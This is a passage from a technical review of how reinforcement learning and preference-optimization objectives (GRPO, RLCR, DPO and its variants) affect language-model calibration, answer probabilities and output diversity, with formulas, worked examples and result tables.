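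Jin and colleagues found a similar loss of separation in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before training, right answers had a higher average log-probability per token than wrong ones. GRPO raised both averages and narrowed the gap. They then added a term to the objective that rewarded or penalized entropy. Overconfidence and the loss of entropy were both greatest when entropy was penalized, smaller under ordinary GRPO, and smaller still as the reward for entropy increased.

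Jin and colleagues call this a potential correlation. They changed the entropy term deliberately, so their result is better evidence than a correlation across unrelated models. But rewarding entropy lowers token probabilities almost by definition, so lower confidence is expected. The change in the confidence gap between right and wrong answers is more informative, though it comes from four versions of one model.

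### Rewarding accurate confidence

A reward for correctness does not encourage a model to express uncertainty. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out that most benchmarks also score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it.

Damani and colleagues changed this incentive with reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and states its confidence $q$. With $z = 1$ for a right answer and $z = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

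$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

The subtracted term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty at a stated confidence of 0.7 is $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$. At a stated confidence of 1, it is 0.30.

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $q$, the total expected reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. For a given answer, this is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$, so the model also gets a higher reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The Brier penalty alone wouldn't ensure this, because a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence.

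Other scoring rules can fail in less obvious ways. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right receives an average reward of −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence receives 0. An absolute penalty, $|q-z|$, encourages overconfidence. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.42 at a stated confidence of 0.7 but only 0.30 at 1.

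Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model couldn't always know the answer. They also tested it on six other sets of questions:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUC | Other tests, accuracy | Other tests, ECE | Other tests, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
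| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After the model was trained with the correctness reward, its ECE matched its error rate on both groups of tests, and its AUC was 0.50. A model that always stated 100% confidence would get the same scores. The trained model's ECE improved on HotpotQA, where it had learned to answer more questions correctly, and worsened on the other tests, where its accuracy hardly changed.

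RLCR almost eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. Asking the model trained for correctness to analyze its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without that analysis, the RLCR model's ECE was 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

### Later tests of RLCR

Ma and colleagues repeated RLCR with Qwen3-8B and got an average ECE of 0.139 for stated confidence, compared with 0.372 under GRPO. They report that RLCR lowered accuracy, from 40.0% to 32.8% on AIME 2024. But when both models had to state their confidence, RLCR was more accurate than GRPO on three of the five tests, and the average difference was under one percentage point.

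The DCPO paper attributes the cost to a conflict between accuracy and calibration, since updates that make an overconfident model more accurate also tend to make it more confident. Its proof omits that higher accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. DCPO applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and a separate reward only to the stated confidence. It averaged 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128. The confidence reward uses an absolute penalty, but its target includes the accuracy of the whole group of samples, which weakens the incentive to state certainty.

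Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a limit to what models can learn from RLCR. Before training, the models they tested gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their answers. On-policy training is slow to reinforce rare outputs, so a model that rarely gives a confidence of 0.3 takes a long time to learn when to give it.

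In their RLCR run on Qwen3-8B, ECE fell but AUC did not improve. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower. But Ma and colleagues saw AUC rise under RLCR with the same model and training problems, so the limit does not always prevent improvement.

The researchers propose supervised finetuning before reinforcement learning as a remedy. They sample 50 answers per question and set each answer's confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. They balance the data so that every target is equally common, and don't train the model to imitate the reasoning in wrong answers. This improved calibration and ranking with five reinforcement learning methods.

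### How GRPO can distort a proper reward

Even a proper scoring rule can produce overconfidence if the algorithm rescales the rewards. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of uncertain events, using the logarithmic score as the reward. In one test, Qwen3-4B predicted whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell:

| Algorithm | ECE, simulated events | ECE, gene experiments |
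|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

The cause is easiest to see in a group of two predictions. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model predicts 0.7 once and 0.9 once. The 0.9 prediction scores 0.25 higher than the 0.7 prediction if the event happens and 1.10 lower if it doesn't. On average it scores 0.15 lower, which is correct because 0.7 is the true probability.

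Dividing by the standard deviation turns both gaps into advantages of +1 and −1. The prediction of 0.9 then gets an advantage of +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in the other 30%, so its average advantage is +0.4. In the simulated test, GRPO drove the predictions to the most extreme values available. The calculation doesn't apply directly to RLCR, where the samples in a group can contain different answers, some right and some wrong.

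### Calibration-aware policy optimization

In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) try to restore the ranking of right answers above wrong ones without asking the model to state its confidence. They show that, without division by the standard deviation, GRPO's average update widens the average gap in log-probability per token between right and wrong answers. A large average gap doesn't guarantee a good ranking. If the gaps for three pairs are +0.6, −0.1 and −0.1, the average is positive, but two of the three pairs are in the wrong order.

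Their method, CAPO, replaces the average gap with a logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-t/\tau})$, where $t$ is the gap for one pair. With $\tau = 0.5$, the two misordered pairs each get more than twice the push of the correctly ordered pair. CAPO also excludes right answers that were very unlikely under the original model, which may be lucky guesses, and wrong answers that were very likely under it, which may be nearly correct.

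On AIME 2025, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had an AUC of 0.54 under GRPO and 0.79 under CAPO. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the figures were 0.63 and 0.78. Accuracy was similar or better under CAPO. Adding only the filter to GRPO did not improve AUC, so the gain depends on the new loss. However, AUC measures only how a model's confidence ranks its answers, so a CAPO model could rank them well and still be far too confident in all of them.

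### The sign, the reward and the length of training

The evidence that the sign of the updates causes overconfidence is weak. Positive-only training usually leaves less entropy than negative-only training, so it probably leaves higher confidence too. However, none of these calibration studies compared the two. Supervised finetuning, which uses only positive updates, doubled the share of Tülu 3's confident answers that were wrong, but the supervised Mistral model was better calibrated than its DPO version. Negative-only training could leave a model underconfident if it spreads probability over poor answers.

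There is much stronger evidence that the shape of the reward affects calibration. Damani and colleagues trained the same starting model on the same questions with two different rewards, and its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.37 with one and 0.03 with the other. Bereket and Leskovec nearly eliminated the calibration error by removing a single division from GRPO. Both results concern stated probabilities, so they don't show that a better reward would also calibrate a model's token probabilities.

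Longer training with a reward for correctness can make overconfidence worse, because the reward keeps pushing the model towards certainty after it has learned what it can. Repeated supervised finetuning can also cause overconfidence. Its loss is proper for new questions, but a model that memorizes its training answers can lower the loss further by becoming certain of them.

Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with DPO for ten epochs. They compared it with a version of DPO that stops widening the margin beyond a cap:

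| | ECE | Accuracy | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 1 epoch | 0.282 | 47.6% | 1,630 |
| DPO, 10 epochs | 0.410 | 42.9% | 2,137 |
| Capped DPO, 10 epochs | 0.363 | 47.6% | 1,480 |

Under ordinary DPO, the fall in accuracy is more than a third as large as the increase in ECE. If the models were overconfident in every bin, their average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. That sum rose from about 76% to 84%, and it also reached 84% with the cap. The cap reduced the most confident errors and protected accuracy, but average confidence seems to have risen just as much.

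## How to treat the negative term in preference and reward objectives

Capping the margin is only one way to limit DPO's penalty on rejected answers. Developers can also hold up the preferred answer's probability, weaken the penalty, or aim it at particular tokens. The methods are easier to compare with a shorthand. Let $R^+$ and $R^-$ be the changes in the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers since the reference model. The DPO loss is then

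$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[R^+ - R^-]\big)$$

### Holding up the preferred answer

Researchers tried two simple anchors in 2024. One adds supervised finetuning on the preferred answer, with a weight $c$. The other is DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed:

$$L_{\text{DPO+SFT}} = L_{\text{DPO}} - c\,\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$$

$$L_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[R^+ - R^- - \lambda\max(0,\,-R^+)]\big)$$

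The supervised term always raises the preferred answer's probability. DPO-Positive's extra term acts only when that probability is below its reference value. In the earlier example, Models A and B had the same DPO loss of 0.13, but both answers had become much less likely under Model B. With $\lambda = 1$, DPO-Positive leaves Model A's loss unchanged and raises Model B's to 2.58.

Both anchors act only on the preferred answer. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, instead hold the pair's total probability steady. They add this penalty to a length-adjusted DPO loss and call the result N-DPO:

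$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y^+)+\bar\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)^2$$

Here $\bar\pi(y)$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The squared term is 0.006 for Model A and 1.17 for Model B. If the rejected answer becomes less likely, the preferred one has to become more likely so that the total stays steady.

With the length adjustment, the two averages can add up to more than 1. If both are 0.8 in the reference model, the total is 1.6. The preferred answer's average can't exceed 1, so once the rejected answer's average falls below 0.6, the penalty has the side effect of working against lowering it further.

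Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback for one epoch. The table gives win rates against GPT-4, adjusted for answer length, and the average change on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning:

| Training | Win rate, Mistral-7B | Win rate, Llama-3.1-8B | Win rate, OLMo-7B | Tests, Mistral | Tests, Llama | Tests, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% | – | – | – |
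| DPO | 23.7% | 21.7% | 9.0% | −2.8 | −3.3 | −1.6 |
| N-DPO | 25.5% | 25.0% | 9.9% | −1.0 | +3.0 | +0.7 |
| DPO with a supervised term | 20.1% | 4.1% | 2.7% | +3.9 | +0.5 | −4.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2% | 15.9% | 4.4% | +0.8 | +1.4 | +1.3 |

N-DPO beat DPO on both measures for all three models, though its lead in win rate was modest. The older anchors erased most or all of DPO's gain. The supervised term did especially badly with Llama, which ranked only 38% of unseen UltraFeedback pairs correctly, worse than guessing. The supervised term may have overwhelmed the preference loss in that run. UltraFeedback's preferred answers also come from other models, and imitating them can make a strong model worse. But the same kind of term prevented the loss of refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment, so its value depends on the quality of the preferred answers.

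The new penalty was less reliable with SimPO. It raised OLMo's win rate from 5.2% to 8.7% but lowered its test scores by a further 4 points, and it slightly reduced Llama's win rate.

Im and colleagues also found that DPO changed the log-probabilities of most tokens in Llama's answers by less than 2.5, but the largest drop in an answer was typically about 10. A few tokens therefore account for much of the displacement, which helps explain why a model can write better answers while the preferred answers lose probability. N-DPO mainly reduced these extreme drops.

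### Weakening the penalty

Several newer methods multiply the rejected term by a coefficient $a$, usually below one:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[R^+ - a R^-]\big)$$

They differ in what makes $a$ small:

- Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, lower it once the gap between the two answers exceeds a target that grows with their length.
- Mouiche and Bahi lower it when the rejected answer is unlikely. Their method, Gate-DPO, uses $a = \sigma(50\,[s - 0.1])$, where $s$ is the geometric mean of the rejected answer's token probabilities.
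- Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MaPPO*, set it to the difference between the scores that a reward model gives the two answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

MaPPO therefore protects rejected answers that are nearly as good as the preferred ones, whether or not they are unlikely.

In all three methods, the optimizer treats $a$ as a constant. A value below one makes the loss depend on the overall level, so with $a = 0.5$, Model A has a loss of 0.25 and Model B a loss of 1.50. A smaller $a$ also reduces the harm from similar answers. In the earlier example of entangled gradients, the preferred answer's log-probability changed by $4 - 4.8 = -0.8$ under DPO, but with $a = 0.5$ it changes by $4 - 2.4 = +1.6$.

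In the same example, the rejected answer's change is $4.8 - 9a$. At $a = 0.5$ this is +0.3, so the rejected answer also becomes more likely, as Mouiche and Bahi saw in some runs with LLaMA-7B. Since a small $a$ has all these effects, the success of these methods is consistent with all three explanations (squeezing, similarity and a free overall level).

#### An unlikely rejected answer, worked through

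Suppose a rejected answer has 50 tokens with a typical probability of 0.05 each. Later in training the typical probability has halved to 0.025, so $R^-$ is about −34.7. The preferred answer is still at its reference probability, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The table gives the push on each answer's log-probability as a multiple of $\beta$, with the preferred answer's upward push first and the rejected answer's downward push second:

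| Method | At the start | After the fall |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.03, 0.03 |
| Gate-DPO, whole answer | 0.50, 0.04 | 0.48, 0.01 |
| Gate-DPO, least likely tokens | 0.50, 0.22 | 0.18, 0.08 |
| MaPPO, reward gap of 0.04 | 0.50, 0.02 | 0.47, 0.02 |
| MaPPO, reward gap of 0.8 | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.06, 0.05 |

The third row uses Gate-DPO's second version, which replaces $s$ with the 10th percentile of the answer's token probabilities and lowers the threshold from 0.1 to 0.005. At these settings $a$ can't fall below 0.44, and the row uses that value.

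At the start, Gate-DPO cuts the penalty to less than a tenth of its size under DPO. After the fall, DPO has almost stopped updating the pair, while Gate-DPO still pushes the preferred answer up at nearly full strength. By then, the token version penalizes the rejected answer more than twice as hard as DPO does. MaPPO gives little protection when the reward gap is large, even if the rejected answer is very unlikely.

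#### How well the coefficients work

Mouiche and Bahi compared the two gates with other remedies on Pythia-410M and Anthropic-HH. The table gives changes in log-probability, in nats:

| Method | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −27.6 | 14.5 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.6 | −25.1 | 14.8 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −7.8 | 8.5 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −3.0 | 7.8 |
| Gate-DPO, whole answer | +1.2 | −1.4 | 8.5 |
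| Gate-DPO, least likely tokens | +1.3 | −3.9 | 8.9 |

DPO-Shift applies the same coefficient to every pair at a given point in training. IPO replaces the DPO loss with $(R^+ - R^- - \tfrac{1}{2\beta})^2$, which stops training from widening the margin without limit. Cal-DPO keeps the DPO loss but adds two squared terms that pull $R^+$ toward $+\tfrac{1}{2\beta}$ and $R^-$ toward $-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}$.

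The two gates did about equally well, although one can cut the penalty far more than the other. The balance between raising the preferred answer and lowering the rejected one may therefore matter more than the size of the penalty. Cal-DPO nearly matched them without adjusting for how unlikely the rejected answer was, which suggests that setting the two levels directly gives most of the same benefit.

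Gate-DPO raised the probability of preferred answers in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets, but the threshold needs to be set carefully. When Mouiche and Bahi first trained Pythia on both kinds of answer and lowered the threshold to 0.03, the gate rarely activated and preferred answers lost 5.4 nats of log-probability. Language-model judges favored the gated versions in every comparison, by 52% to 69%, but the comparisons used only 30 prompts, so the evidence on answer quality is thin.

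Lan and colleagues provide more evidence about quality. For each prompt they sampled eight answers, kept the best and worst according to a reward model, and trained with and without their coefficient. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard both compare a model's answers with those of a version of GPT-4:

| Model | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, MaPPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, MaPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
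| Mistral-7B | 18.2% | 30.6% | 14.2% | 18.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.5% | 28.4% | 22.4% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.0% | 38.2% | 45.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 46.3% | 51.7% | 81.4% | 87.1% |

These are large gains across three model families. But MaPPO also uses the reward model's scores, while DPO uses only the ranking, so the extra information may explain part of the improvement. Lan and colleagues measured displacement in one example, where two correct solutions to a problem scored 0.95 and 0.91. The preferred solution's log-probability fell from −14.3 to −121.5 under DPO but rose to −10.4 under MaPPO. MaPPO still lowered the log-probability of the rejected solution, which was also correct, from −43.4 to −321.1.

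ACPO's coefficient is

$$a = \frac{r^+ - \delta\,(|y^+| + |y^-|)}{r^-}, \qquad r^\pm = \beta R^\pm$$

with $\delta = 0.1$ and $a$ limited in practice to between 0.3 and 0.95. It is unclear how strongly this weakens the penalty. If both answers in the worked example have 50 tokens, the formula gives the upper limit of 0.95 even after the fall. Without the factor $\beta$ in $r$, it would give the lower limit of 0.3. Huang and colleagues describe $\delta$ as a gain in log-probability per token, which fits the version without $\beta$ better.

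They tested the method on InternVL3, a family of models that read both images and text. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the preferred answers' reward ended near +2 under DPO and near +10 under ACPO. The DPO reward rose early and then declined, but it still ended above the reference level. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in an image, ACPO scored 89.2, DPO 86.9 and the original model 88.5. The training data were private and all the models came from one family, so other researchers can't easily check the result.

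### Sparing the tokens that good answers share

A rejected answer often contains correct facts and calculations. NTHR protects the tokens that express them from the penalty in GRPO, and Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) do something similar in DPO with *GAW-PO*. They attribute the damage from the negative term to similarity at the token level.

Their method computes the gradient $g_t$ of each rejected token's log-probability. It compares this with the gradient $g^+$ of the preferred answer in the same pair and with the average gradient $\bar g^+$ of all the preferred answers in the dataset:

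$$s_t = \max\big(g_t\cdot g^+,\; g_t\cdot\bar g^+\big), \qquad w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right)$$

A large positive $s_t$ means that penalizing the token would also lower the probability of good answers. The weight $w_t$ then multiplies that token's share of $R^-$. This method takes context into account, while an older one compares only the words themselves. If a wrong calculation uses the number 2 and the preferred answer contains a 2 elsewhere, the older method would not penalize the mistake.

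GAW-PO's weights can only range from 0.27 to 0.73, so it weakens the penalty on every token, including the mistakes, but never removes it entirely. Dutulescu and colleagues tested whether this general weakening explained the benefit. Random or uniform weights with the same average did worse, so the benefit also depends on which tokens get the lower weights.

To evaluate GAW-PO, researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on about 209,000 pairs and tested it on 11 benchmarks. The average score was 39.9% before training, 41.0% with DPO, 41.3% with the best competing method and 42.0% with GAW-PO. Two benchmarks, one for reasoning and one for code, accounted for almost three quarters of the gain over DPO. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GAW-PO scored 29.8%, below both DPO (33.3%) and the model before training (31.5%).

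The difference was much larger when Dutulescu and colleagues reduced $\beta$. DPO did best at about 0.02, but at 0.002 the model trained with it lost nearly all its ability. GAW-PO reached its highest average, 47.8%, at 0.002, which also beat DPO's best result at any setting. This is the strongest evidence for the method, but all of it comes from one model. Computing the weights took 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, though developers can reuse them. The weights are based on the model before training, so they may become less accurate as the model changes.

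### Penalties in reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues blame the loss of variety in reinforcement learning on both signs of update. Their method, Anchored Policy Optimization, leaves rewards alone. When a token $y$ has a negative advantage, it replaces GRPO's probability ratio with

$$\lambda\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)} - b\,\frac{\sum_{k\in S}\pi_\theta(k)}{\sum_{k\in S}\pi_{\text{ref}}(k)}$$

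where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that sampled the answer, $S$ contains the reference model's eight likeliest tokens except $y$, $\lambda$ is 1.05 and $b$ is 0.1. Training lowers this quantity, so it pushes $y$ down and pulls the plausible alternatives up as a group.

The pull is weakest on alternatives that have become rare. If the group's total probability is $M$, the pull on the logit of token $k$ is proportional to $p_k(1-M)$, so an alternative with a probability of 0.3 gets 300 times the pull of one at 0.001. The method therefore discourages probability from moving to implausible tokens, but the most likely token in the group still gains the most.

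The table gives averages over five mathematics tests, with 256 samples per problem for pass@$k$ on three of them and 16 on the other two:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@1 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@k | Llama-3.2-3B, pass@1 | Llama-3.2-3B, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 77.0% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 76.6% | 25.1% | 43.8% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 44.5% | 75.1% | 22.0% | 47.0% |
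| Anchored Policy Optimization | 50.7% | 78.1% | 25.5% | 47.1% |

On the Qwen model, most of the gain over GRPO in pass@$k$ comes from solving two extra problems on small tests. The gain in pass@1 depends on the settings. With $\lambda$ at 1.0 instead of 1.05, pass@1 was 49.2%, only half a point above GRPO. On Llama, the method recovered about 3 of the 11 points of pass@$k$ that GRPO had lost. The ordinary KL penalty recovered about as many, but its pass@1 was lower.

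#### When only rejections are reliable

A program that fails a test is wrong, but one that passes may still contain bugs. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues found that between 20% and 67% of the programs that passed the public tests were wrong, depending on the benchmark. When a language model checked its own mathematics, more than 95% of its rejections were correct, but only about 55% of the answers it accepted were correct. It rejected at most 13% of the wrong answers.

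Rewarding every accepted answer would reinforce these hidden mistakes. Negative-only policy optimization therefore applies the NPO loss from unlearning to rejected answers and ignores the accepted ones, except to count them. If the checker accepts $c$ of $G$ answers to a question, the loss is

$$L = \frac{c}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i\,\text{rejected}} L_{\text{NPO}}(y_i)$$

The total weight on a question is proportional to $c(G-c)$, so it is greatest when the checker accepts half the answers. It is zero when the checker rejects every answer, because the model has then produced no better alternative.

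After training on programming problems from CodeContests, Qwen3-4B produced these results:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 33.5% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 40.7% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 22.4% | 37.0% | 47.6% | 63.6% |
| Negative-only | 26.9% | 40.6% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

The negative-only model solved many problems that the original model missed in 512 attempts. This is a stronger result than Zhu and colleagues found on MATH, where negative-only training matched the base model at the largest $k$. But GRPO scored 10 points higher than negative-only training on a single attempt, even with the imperfect checker. Negative-only training suits developers who can sample many programs and test them more thoroughly later. All the experiments used two Qwen3 models.

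Removing the factor $c/G$ lowered performance. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, improved on GRPO by penalizing answers to questions the model got entirely wrong. Their tasks had reliable checkers, and their method also kept the rewards for right answers, so both results may hold.

### Matching the remedy to the symptom

No study has compared all these methods on the same model and data, and the researchers ran their competitors' methods themselves. Four of the studies compared IPO with DPO, and the results varied with the set-up. Mouiche and Bahi found far less displacement with IPO. In Huang and colleagues' tests on POPE, IPO beat DPO with the larger model but lost with the smaller one. IPO scored slightly below DPO in Dutulescu and colleagues' tests. In Lan and colleagues' tests, it won on Arena-Hard and lost on AlpacaEval. A lead of a point or two in one of these studies is therefore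 a weak reason to choose a method.

It is safer to start from the fault that a developer actually observes. The logs should come from prompts outside the training set:

| Symptom | What to log | Remedy with the best evidence | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answers become less likely | Log-probabilities of preferred, rejected and unrelated answers, and of the worst token in each | Gate-DPO, or Cal-DPO's fixed targets | Little testing of answer quality |
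| The model repeats one token | The largest share of lost probability that any one token gains, and repetition in samples | A supervised term combined with control of the shared offset | Mainly one model and one dataset |
| pass@k falls | Entropy, and pass@k next to the original model's | A smaller weight on rewards, as in Weighted-REINFORCE | Mostly Qwen models; single-attempt results vary |
| Preference learning stalls | The average of $\sigma(-\beta[R^+ - aR^-])$, which scales the updates | Gate-DPO | Larger updates don't guarantee better answers |
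| Reinforcement learning stalls | The share of questions whose sampled answers all get the same reward | Penalties on all-wrong groups, if the checker is reliable | One study, on mathematics |

A fall in the preferred answer's probability doesn't always need a remedy, because the lost probability may go to equally good answers. Developers should read samples before changing the loss. If the preferred and rejected answers in a pair are very similar, filtering out such pairs may be enough. SquaredPO also slows the fall.

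The average that the table lists for stalled preference learning also shrinks when training succeeds. On Pythia and Anthropic-HH, it fell by 44% early in training under DPO and by about 25% with either gate. A low value indicates a problem only if the model still ranks many unseen pairs wrongly or its answers have stopped improving. None of these changes to the penalty is a tested fix for overconfidence, and a reward based on a proper scoring rule has much better support.
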